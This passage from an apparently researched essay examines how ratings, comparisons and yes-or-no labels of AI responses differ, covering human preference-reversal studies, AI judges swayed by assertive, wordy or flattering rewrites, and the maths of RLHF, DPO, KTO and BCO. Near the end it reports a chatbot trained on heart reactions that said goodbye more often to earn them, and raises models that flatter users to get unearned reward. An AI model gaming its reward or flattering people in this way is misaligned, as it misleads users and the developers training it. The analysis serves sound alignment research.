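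If this explanation is right, giving people the missing information should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. The students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players would pay more for the clearer one ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one would pay more if it was the larger one ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, they valued the clearer player more, both when they saw the two together ($222 against $186) and when they saw only one ($222 against $177).

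A developer could similarly give raters a guide that describes very good and very bad responses. The guide's contents affect which differences raters notice. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one of four scores.

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
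|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew the average distinguished scores above it from scores below it but rated 1,300 and 1,400 much the same. Those who knew the range distinguished all four scores. If a guide defines only where "acceptable" begins, raters may therefore give reliable yes-or-no answers that show little about which acceptable response is better.

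### How well the reversals replicate

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the hiring experiment with 896 Americans and found only part of the original pattern. People who saw only one candidate offered about $89,000 if the candidate had high grades and $79,000 if the candidate had experience. People who saw both offered about $89,000 and $88,000, so seeing the candidates together closed the gap without reversing it. These averages are approximate because people chose salaries in steps of $10,000. The replication also kept the original five-point grade scale, which is unfamiliar to many Americans, and employers' views of grades and experience may have changed since 1996.

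A similar pattern appears in replications of Hsee (1998), which reports cases where people valued less over more. In one case, a smaller set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and a larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People would pay more for the smaller set when they saw only one set, and more for the larger set when they saw both. Similarly, an AI response with extra correct material and a few errors might be rated lower than a shorter response without errors when raters read each one alone.

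Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 studies. The replication had 403 participants, according to the summary of a conference talk about it, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). People preferred less in separate evaluation in all three studies, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The preference for more in joint evaluation was much weaker than in the original, falling from 0.92 to 0.33 in one study and from 0.37 to 0.09 in another. The talk's summary suggests that the proposed mechanism may be wrong, since the joint result should have been the easy one to reproduce.

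Complete reversals still occur. In a preregistered experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 people rated how likely they were to buy candy from students raising money towards a goal. People who saw two students gave the one farther from the goal a higher rating (5.90 to 4.73). Among people who saw only one student, ratings were higher when that student was closer to the goal (5.78 to 5.33), though this difference was only just statistically significant. The human evidence suggests that judging options one at a time changes how much weight people give to different features, but often not by enough to reverse the order.

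In a 1992 experiment on acceptability, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour and judge possible settlements. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When people compared the two, 75% judged the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the acceptability of each settlement separately, 71% gave the equal one a higher rating.

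Hsee and colleagues think people couldn't tell whether $600 was a good settlement until they saw the $500 one, but could recognize unequal treatment immediately. Bazerman and two colleagues later proposed that people do what they want when they see one option and what they think they should do when they compare options. If the later explanation is right, telling people the range of possible settlements wouldn't remove the reversal.

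Paid raters usually read many responses one after another, which gives them some basis for comparison. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested this intermediate case by asking people how ethical it would be to fund various cancer treatments, some of which saved more lives while others caused less suffering. People gave more weight to survival when they saw two treatments together than when they saw them in sequence. Lemli and Landy expected sequential judgments to show a weaker effect than fully separate ones, because earlier items make later ones easier to judge. An experienced rater of AI responses may be less prone to these reversals than a student who sees one job candidate.

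Joint evaluation can also raise or lower ratings without changing the order. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Hsee and France Leclerc in which seeing two products together made high-quality products look less attractive and low-quality products look more attractive. Two excellent AI responses might each be rated lower side by side than alone, so a developer shouldn't apply a threshold set for one format to ratings collected in the other.

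### When a third response changes the choice between two

Adding an option can also change how people compare the existing ones. In the decoy effect, an option that few people choose draws votes towards a similar but better one. Suppose half of users prefer a short answer to a question and half prefer a detailed one. The developer then adds a third answer that is slightly less detailed than the detailed one and contains an error. The detailed answer is better than the new one in every respect, but the short answer is better only in some. If this makes the detailed answer look more attractive, it may win 56% of the votes, against 40% for the short answer and 4% for the flawed one.

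Under Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between two options fixed, the short and detailed answers should instead receive 48% each. The decoy effect is also the opposite of the effect of the near-copies discussed earlier, which take votes from the response they resemble.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for a related effect in AI judges. They had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. The order reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller when the replaced response came last in the list, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first.

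The result shows that a supposedly irrelevant response can change an AI judge's ranking. It doesn't show that these judges have the human bias, because the researchers didn't design the replacements as decoys. When a developer asks for a ranking of several responses and then breaks it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the winner of a pair may depend on what else was in the list. A judge who sees one response at a time can't see a decoy beside it, but a recently judged response might have a similar influence.

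### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of AI responses agree. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model now far out of date. Thirteen people rated 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with the option of calling a pair equal. The researchers combined three people's answers on each item, rounding the average to a whole number for ratings and taking the majority choice for comparisons. They also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks, which gave them 42,000 more pairs.

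To compare the methods, the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. A response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tied. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the human-judged pairs and 58% of the AI-judged pairs. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures. The table groups the results by type of agreement or disagreement.

| Result of the two methods | People | GPT-3.5 |
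|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie under both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie under one, winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie under one method, which is weak evidence of conflicting preferences because rounding creates ties. For example, average ratings of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, but a person who compares the two responses may still see which is better. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of the human-judged pairs, or 34% of the pairs where both methods picked a winner. For GPT-3.5, the second figure is 38%. Unrelated methods would pick opposite winners in about 50% of the pairs where both picked one.

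Raters also disagree with each other when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement. Their scoring gave full credit when the answers matched and half credit when only one was a tie. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons agree at a nearly identical rate:

40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1%

This means that much of the disagreement between methods could be ordinary noise. If two responses differ by 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale and two panels of three people each choose the better one, the panels will pick opposite winners 35% of the time, even though both use the same method. Neither kind of agreement is necessarily high, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and wins would agree about 56% of the time.

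The two agreement figures aren't fully comparable, however. The figure for raters measures agreement between one person and a group, while the figure for methods measures agreement between two groups. Groups are less noisy than individuals, so if the method made no difference, the second figure should have been higher than the first. The method may therefore have a real effect. Langsford and co-authors' linguistic experiments avoided this problem by also comparing two groups that did the same task.

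The pairs on which people's ratings and comparisons disagreed tended to have closer ratings. The two ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the methods picked opposite winners, and by 1.58 when they picked the same one. This fits the view that both methods measure one scale with noise, but it would also fit a small difference in how the methods weight a feature, since that would matter most for close pairs.

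Explanations that people gave in a separate exercise suggest that some disagreements weren't just noise. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, with several other rules. Both responses broke the rules. The people who compared them mostly chose the longer one, and one said it at least "manages to make a riddle out of it". The people who rated each response alone checked it against the instructions and gave the longer one a 2 and the other a 4. Those who compared the responses seem to have judged which failure was more interesting, but this is one example that the researchers selected.

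A third method separated the effect of the display from the effect of the question. People saw two responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the resulting order differed from the order when people rated responses one at a time. Since the scale was the same, the difference must come from the display or from noise. Repeating the one-at-a-time ratings with new people would show how much of it is noise.

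Ties mean something different for GPT-3.5. The comparison prompt required the model to pick one of the two responses. The researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. The 47% of pairs recorded as ties are therefore pairs where the order of presentation affected the answer, rather than pairs the model judged equal. In a smaller check, disagreement between the methods was 50% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-3.5. This suggests that better judges may be more consistent, though both models are several generations old.

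### Which model wins under each method

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the choice between ratings and comparisons changes which model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest for each prompt. People and GPT-3.5 judged the selected responses against answers from an older OpenAI model, using both methods. The table shows which reward model's selections had the higher win rate. The GPT-3.5 rows come from a repeat of the experiment with a different type of reward model.

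| Judge and method | Reward model ahead | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People, comparisons | Trained on comparisons | 5.9 |
| People, ratings | Trained on ratings | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, comparisons | Trained on comparisons | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ratings | Trained on ratings | 5.7 |

In every row, the reward model whose training labels match the evaluation method wins. Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency. The human evidence for it comes only from comparisons, where the model trained on comparisons was ahead. When people rated responses, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 percentage points, which is effectively a tie because, with 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

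The winner clearly changed when GPT-3.5 was the judge. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format. Each reward model still did better under its own method when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the same formula, so the training formula doesn't explain the result.

A developer who wants to know which of two models is better therefore has to decide which method to trust. One reason to prefer ratings is that people who use a chatbot generally see one response at a time. But a user who sees only a smooth, incomplete medical answer may like it because they can't tell what is missing, which is a reason to prefer comparisons. Writing about hiring, Wong and Feldman similarly argue that researchers shouldn't assume joint evaluation leads to the better decision, and should check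 each method against the decision-maker's goals.

### AI judges and irrelevant features

Joint evaluation can also give weight to a feature that shouldn't count. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open models as judges, two small and two large, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For conversations from a public benchmark, they recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

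| Style of the rewritten response | Flips in comparisons | Flips in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not reliably better. When judges compared responses, the assertive style flipped 42.5% of the larger Llama model's preferences and 33.3% of the smaller one's. Rewriting a response can also change its wording in ways unrelated to the intended style, and those changes may have caused some of the flips. A neutral rewrite would help separate their effect from that of the style.

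To test cases where the right answer was known, the researchers also wrote 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Software could check whether a response followed these rules, and the researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. When two responses followed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal ratings in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the two responses, the same judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties, and they mostly favoured the restyled response.

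These preferences could mislead a developer who trains on them. If two responses are equally good and the judge picks the assertive one every time, the reward model learns to score assertive responses higher. The bias could also raise a model's position in public rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on ratings.

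The evaluability hypothesis is one possible explanation. A judge that sees a single response may not notice how assertive it is, but would easily notice this beside a more cautious response. Showing responses side by side would then bring out differences whether or not they are relevant, as it did with the number of KY programs.

### Whether ratings are more robust or just less sensitive

A judge can have a low rate of flips without judging well. A judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip, but its ratings would be useless. Irrelevant features might leave ratings unchanged only because the ratings don't reflect small differences of any kind.

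Suppose a judge's impression of a response equals its quality, plus 0.4 if the tone is assertive, and the judge rounds this impression to a whole number to give a rating. A cautious response has a quality of 5.2, and an assertive one has a quality of 4.9.

| | Cautious | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Judge's impression | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Rating | 5 | 5 |

When comparing the two responses, the judge wrongly picks the assertive one. When rating them one at a time, the judge gives both the same score, which avoids the error but doesn't identify the cautious response as better. The judge is equally biased in both cases, but the bias doesn't show up on the rating scale.

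This account can be tested against Tripathi and colleagues' data. If ratings were just a coarser version of the impression behind comparisons, rounding could turn a preference for one response into a tie, but not into a preference for the other. Apart from noise, ratings would therefore never correctly favour a response that the judge wrongly rejected in a comparison.

The relevant experiment paired a response that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without any change of style, comparisons and ratings both usually identified the better response, especially when the other broke several rules. When the researchers made the rule-breaking response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, most of all if it broke only one or two rules, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. Ties can't explain this difference, because ratings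 counted as accurate only if they put the better response ahead. For these prompts, ratings were more robust to the change in tone, and the choice of method affected how much tone counted relative to the rules.

The result may not extend to qualities that are harder to check. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing another response, so separate evaluation should handle formatting rules well. The medical answer that omits half of what a patient needs is harder to judge on its own. Ratings can also miss real differences between responses of similar quality, as they did in Wang and co-authors' dataset.

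The judges in this experiment were AI models from 2024, so the rates of 35% and 9% may not apply to people or to current models. A fuller test would measure the effects of both relevant and irrelevant changes to the same responses under each method. Suppose correcting a factual error flips 60% of comparisons and 15% of ratings, while an assertive rewrite flips 35% and 9%. Under both methods, the correction would then flip about 1.7 times as many judgments as the rewrite, so ratings would be less sensitive to both changes but no better at distinguishing substance from style. If the correction flipped 50% of ratings instead, ratings would be much better at making that distinction.

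## Whether training preserves the difference between the labels

Two sets of labels can disagree and still produce the same model, because a training method uses only some of the information in its labels. Bansal and co-authors used their reward models only to choose among finished responses. When a developer uses labels to train the policy itself, the outcome also depends on the training formula and the objective the developer sets.

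### When the threshold cancels

The objective of standard RLHF, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, is in words:

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the reliability of a rater, and drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

π(A) = π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

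The trained policy gives response A the probability π(A), the starting model gives it π₀(A), and r(A) is the reward for response A. Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies each numerator and Z by e^(c/β), so the policy doesn't change. If the three responses from the first section, with qualities of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 69%, 25% and 6%. Subtracting the strict rater's threshold of 1.5 or the lenient rater's threshold of 0.5 from each reward gives the same percentages.

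*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same policy, but can imply very different levels of satisfaction. A policy can therefore be optimal under this objective even if people find every response it writes unacceptable.

The threshold matters when one option has a fixed reward. Suppose each response earns its quality minus the threshold, and the policy can also stay silent for a reward of 0. If silence starts out as likely as each of the three responses, the best policy stays silent 29% of the time with the strict rater and 13% with the lenient one. Cursor's reward of 0 for showing nothing and Rho and Lee's outside option both fix the zero point in this way.

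### A steady policy and a risky one

The threshold also matters when the developer rewards the policy for the chance of a yes, σ(r − t), instead of for quality. Suppose users often send requests with two possible meanings. A steady policy writes a general answer that covers both and always scores 1 above the threshold. A risky policy guesses the meaning and is right half the time, scoring 4 above the threshold when right and 1 below when wrong.

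| | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, relative to the threshold | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of a yes | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Chance of winning a comparison | 46% | 54% |

The steady policy's chance of a yes is σ(1), or 0.73. The risky policy's chance is 0.63, the average of σ(4), or 0.98, and σ(−1), or 0.27. When a rater compares the two, the risky answer is either 3 better or 2 worse, so its chance of winning is 0.54, the average of σ(3) and σ(−2). Acceptance favours the steady policy because the risky policy's good answers are only 0.25 more likely to get a yes than the steady policy's answers, while its bad answers are 0.46 less likely.

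The raters in this example all agree about which response is better. The two targets favour different policies because the policy can't predict which of its guesses will succeed. If it could, it would give the excellent answer every time, and both targets would reward that.

A disagreement about where the threshold is can by itself reverse which policy a developer ends up with. If raters became stricter by one unit, the steady policy would land exactly on the threshold and get a yes 50% of the time, while the risky one would get a yes 54% of the time.

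Whether training preserves the difference also depends on how the developer uses the labels. A reward model trained on yes-or-no answers can output either the chance of a yes or its log-odds, which equal quality minus the threshold (r − t). Maximizing the average log-odds is the same as maximizing average quality, because the threshold is constant, so the risky policy again scores higher. Rewarding the chance of a yes makes more sense where a bad answer does real harm, as with drug doses, than where a user can ask again.

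### What DPO learns from pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that trains on pairs without a reward model, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(A) = β × s(A) + β × log Z, where s(A) = log(π(A) / π₀(A))

The quantity s(A) measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. It is 0 at the start, positive if the policy now favours the response and negative if it avoids it. In the gap between two responses to the same prompt, log Z cancels. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the rater preferred A to B:

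loss = −log σ(β(s(A) − s(B)))

Training lowers this loss by widening the gap between s(A) and s(B). The formula includes neither a threshold nor any other information about how good each response is on its own.

As a side effect, training can make the preferred response less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the other to 1%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the policy now writes the preferred response half as often. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) call this "unlearning" in *SLIME* and propose a loss with an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely.

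The problem is most likely when the two responses are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes training data in which the good and bad responses often differed only in one value that the model passed to a software tool. During DPO training, both kinds of response became less probable.

### Where KTO puts its reference point

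Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked "desirable" or "undesirable" and adapts the value function from research on loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original curve with the logistic function, which is easier to train with:

loss for a desirable response = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s(A) − z)))

loss for an undesirable response = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − s(A))))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and z is the reference point. The loss decreases as a desirable response rises above z or an undesirable one falls below it.

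In the theory, z is the average of s over all the responses the current policy might write to the prompt, which equals the policy's drift from the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response in relation to everything the model could have written. Since writing new responses during training is slow, they use a shortcut:

1. Take a small batch of prompts and responses.
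2. Match each prompt with the response to a different prompt.
3. Average s over these mismatched pairs.
4. If the average is negative, use 0 instead.

KTO computes s and the reference point z using only the policy, the starting model and the text. When training begins, the policy and the starting model are identical, so s and z are both 0 whether the labels came from a strict rater or a lenient one. KTO therefore assumes a reference point for raters rather than measuring it.

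A rater's threshold can still affect the result through the labels. Suppose raters accept a response with probability p and the two weights are equal to 1. Writing S for σ(β(s(A) − z)), the average loss is:

p(1 − S) + (1 − p)S = p + (1 − 2p)S

With equal weights, minimizing the KTO loss makes a response more likely if raters accept it more than half the time (p > 1/2) and less likely if they accept it less than half the time. In general, the cut-off is λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D), so the developer sets it by choosing the weights. Cursor's 25% cut-off follows from the same arithmetic.

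KTO can preserve raters' disagreement about how acceptable responses are, while DPO erases it. Suppose a developer trains a separate policy on many of each rater's labels for the three responses in the earlier example, with β = 0.1. The strict rater accepts only one response, the first, more than half the time, so after long enough training with KTO, the policy would write almost nothing else. The lenient rater also accepts the second more than half the time, so the KTO policy would split roughly 72% to 28% between the two. DPO would produce the same policy for both raters because they make the same comparisons.

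The reference point z affects how strongly each label changes the policy, but it doesn't move this cut-off. The effect is strongest when s equals z and fades on either side. A desirable response has almost no effect once the policy gives it a very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but can also make it ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

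KTO does penalize the fall in the preferred response's probability from 10% to 5%. With β = 1 and z = 0, the loss on that response rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The loss therefore uses a kind of absolute standard, but it is based on how likely the starting model was to write the response, not how good a rater thought it was. KTO can still make both preferred and rejected responses less likely when training steps are too large.

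### Reference points in later methods

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that KTO's reference point hinders training. When they tracked it in one run, it fell to zero early and stayed there. Mismatched responses tend to become less likely during training, so the average change in their log-probability is negative, and KTO's shortcut for estimating the reference point replaces it with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this when the starting model has already learned from the same desirable responses, and say that developers can then set the reference point to 0.

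Jung and colleagues' own method, BCO, treats training as a yes-or-no prediction task:

loss for a thumbs-up = −log σ(βs(A) − δ)

loss for a thumbs-down = −log σ(δ − βs(A))

The reference point δ is halfway between the average βs for responses with a thumbs-up and the average for those with a thumbs-down. Because δ lies between the accepted and rejected responses, it looks more like an acceptance threshold than KTO's z does. But like z, it is computed from the policy's probabilities, so it moves as the policy changes.

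Jung and colleagues chose δ to make training on single labels behave as much like DPO as possible. They proved that the sum of the BCO losses for a good and a bad response is always greater than the DPO loss for the pair, so lowering that sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. If the good response has a value of 3 and the bad one has a value of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO losses add up to 1.36 if δ is 0, but only to 0.63 if δ is 2.

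The BCO loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a yes equals the real one, which means βs(A) − δ = r(A) − t. Subtracting the same equation for B cancels δ and the threshold t, leaving β(s(A) − s(B)) = r(A) − r(B), which is what DPO learns from comparisons. If δ could take the ideal value for each prompt, a stricter rater would raise δ without changing the policy. BCO uses one δ for all prompts, so the threshold may still have some effect when raters are stricter about some prompts than others.

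Another method computes the reference point differently because one label can be much more common than the other. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write like a particular user. They warn that if BCO averages a whole batch, the reference point drifts toward the more common label. Suppose desirable responses average 2 and undesirable ones −2. In a batch with three undesirable responses for every desirable one, the overall average is −1. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each label and use the midpoint, which stays at 0. BCO's published formula also gives the two groups equal weight, so the improvement is mainly a steadier estimate of each group's average.

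The labels Ma and colleagues use are even further from acceptability judgments. The positive examples are texts the user wrote, and the negative examples are texts by other people, which the user may never have seen and might well have liked. On five writing tasks, models trained with KTO and BCO produced text with less word overlap with the user's real texts than models given ordinary training on that user's writing alone. Ma and colleagues' method did better than all three by estimating how much users have in common and subtracting that from the penalty on other people's texts.

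Some developers have also had trouble keeping KTO stable. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, reports unstable rewards and updates. It suggests that the reference point may be the cause and proposes a modified version, KTO-S. These disputes are about how to keep training stable and effective, and none of the methods is designed to identify the standard a rater had in mind.

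### The original KTO experiments

The KTO experiments from 2024 are the best-known evidence that labels on single responses can replace preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against reference answers from the data. When the models were first trained on good examples, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, significantly on two, and about equally well on the four Pythia models.

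In another experiment, they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on AI feedback and then changed parts of the method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
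| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with a logarithm in the loss, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

KTO did much better than DPO on these two tests, but it scored within a point of DPO on general knowledge and programming, and worse on a test of questions in several languages.

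Fixing the reference point at 0 lowered the score on each test by about 4 points, so the moving reference point helped here. The shape of the loss mattered more. With a logarithm like the one in DPO, KTO lost nearly all its advantage over DPO on mathematics and scored slightly below DPO on reasoning. Most of the gain in this experiment seems to come from the curve, which ignores extreme examples, rather than from using single labels.

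Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO depended on having both responses from each pair. They used KTO to train Mistral-7B on one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These differences are within the margins of error. Separately, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses for a Llama model, and KTO still did better than DPO.

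The gap between the KTO and DPO models was larger when people judged the responses than when GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons for each model, people preferred the KTO model's response to the reference answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time.

These tests show that KTO can learn from unpaired responses, but the labels came from pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues took datasets of comparisons and marked every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive. In the earlier example, the second response would usually be undesirable when paired with the first and desirable when paired with the third, though the strict rater would accept it 38% of the time in either case. Using one response per prompt removes the other response from training, but the label still depends on which of the two won. The experiments therefore compare two ways of learning from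 comparisons and don't test acceptability judgments.

### Weights that reverse loss aversion

If KTO imitated human loss aversion, undesirable responses would count for more than desirable ones. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate from gambles was that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the opposite. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they advise choosing weights so that:

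1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

Gains then count at least as much as losses in total. The loss aversion estimated from gambles would put the ratio of gains to losses at about 0.44. Halving λ_D for the Zephyr model, which doubled the relative weight of undesirable responses, lowered its score on the reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D lowered it to 45.3.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most tests reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a developer trying to prevent toxic responses might do better to give bad responses more weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code with both weights set to 1 and a note that raising the weight on bad responses adds loss aversion. KTO's success with its usual settings is therefore not evidence that people are loss-averse when they judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a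 value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

The recommended weights also move the cut-off for acceptability. Ethayarajh and colleagues used λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1 when they had one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones. If desirable examples are scarce only because the developer collected few of them, these weights correct the imbalance. But if they are scarce because raters reject most responses, the weights train the policy to favour any response that raters accept more than 7% of the time.

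### Training on labels that began as single judgments

A fairer test would use labels that people gave to individual responses. Jung and colleagues came closer to this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each prompt has two responses with separate helpfulness ratings. For BCO and KTO, they converted a rating of 4, the highest, to a thumbs-up and anything lower to a thumbs-down. For DPO, they treated the higher-rated response as the winner and dropped ties. This left 7,221 pairs, or 14,442 single responses.

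In the single-response version of the data, only 38.65% of responses got a thumbs-up, which required the highest rating. No pair in the paired version was tied, so at most one response in each could have that rating, and in about 23% of the pairs neither did. DPO still trained the model to favour the better response in those pairs, whereas BCO and KTO trained it to treat both as bad.

With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four base models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. On ordinary preference pairs, BCO had only matched DPO, and KTO had mostly done worse. This suggests that a cut-off can preserve useful information that pairs lose. BCO's advantage was modest, though. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a Llama model scored 31.4 with BCO, 29.5 with DPO and 27.8 with KTO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

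The comparison with KTO may also be unfair. The paper describes correcting for the shortage of thumbs-up labels by weighting the thumbs-down labels, which were already the majority, by 1.58. Unless the description is wrong, the ratio of gains to losses was about 0.4, far below the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

Software can also judge outputs one at a time, with a threshold that never drifts. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model on programs that had each passed or failed a set of tests. KTO used the pass or fail labels directly, while DPO used pairs of one passing and one failing program. On seven measures, the two methods' results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The one-scale view predicts this when both kinds of label come from a single standard. The result is weak evidence about human raters, because the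 pairs were built from the pass or fail labels and so could not contradict them about which program was better.

Labels from people are less uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from live products, forum votes, and star ratings split into good (4 or 5) and bad (1 or 2) as suitable labels for KTO. Each source has its own threshold, and the loss has no setting that distinguishes them, so pooling them reintroduces the problem of mixing strict and lenient raters.

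Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of a realistic benchmark with yes-or-no labels. Two years later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) still describes the relationships between types of feedback, training methods and evaluation as often unclear.

The largest experiment with real yes-or-no reactions is by Han and colleagues at Meta, who trained a chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

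| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training clearly preserved something specific to the hearts. As the policy scored better on hearts, it scored worse on helpfulness, which was measured by a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The farewells are a likely sign of what the policy had learned, since users often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

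Han and colleagues found that the two scores generally rose and fell together, and they attribute the fall in helpfulness partly to the smaller share of training left for it, so the fall doesn't prove that users and annotators wanted opposite things. Hearts also indicate approval rather than acceptability, and they came from different people than the comparisons did.

Training mainly preserved differences in how the labels ordered responses. The policy generated four responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the best score. Raising or lowering all four scores by the same amount doesn't change which is best, so the shift caused by oversampling hearts would not have affected that choice. However, users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart model sometimes scored valid refusals too low, which could change the order and therefore the choice. Filtering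 the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to keep the policy refusing when it should.

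## Whether approval and choice reward different behaviour

When Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions, the chatbot received more hearts but also said goodbye more often. Critics of approval labels expect results like this because people approve of many things they would never choose if they had to give something up. If people judge more carefully when they compare responses, models trained on comparisons should flatter them less and find fewer ways to get reward without earning it.

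### Why saying yes is cheap

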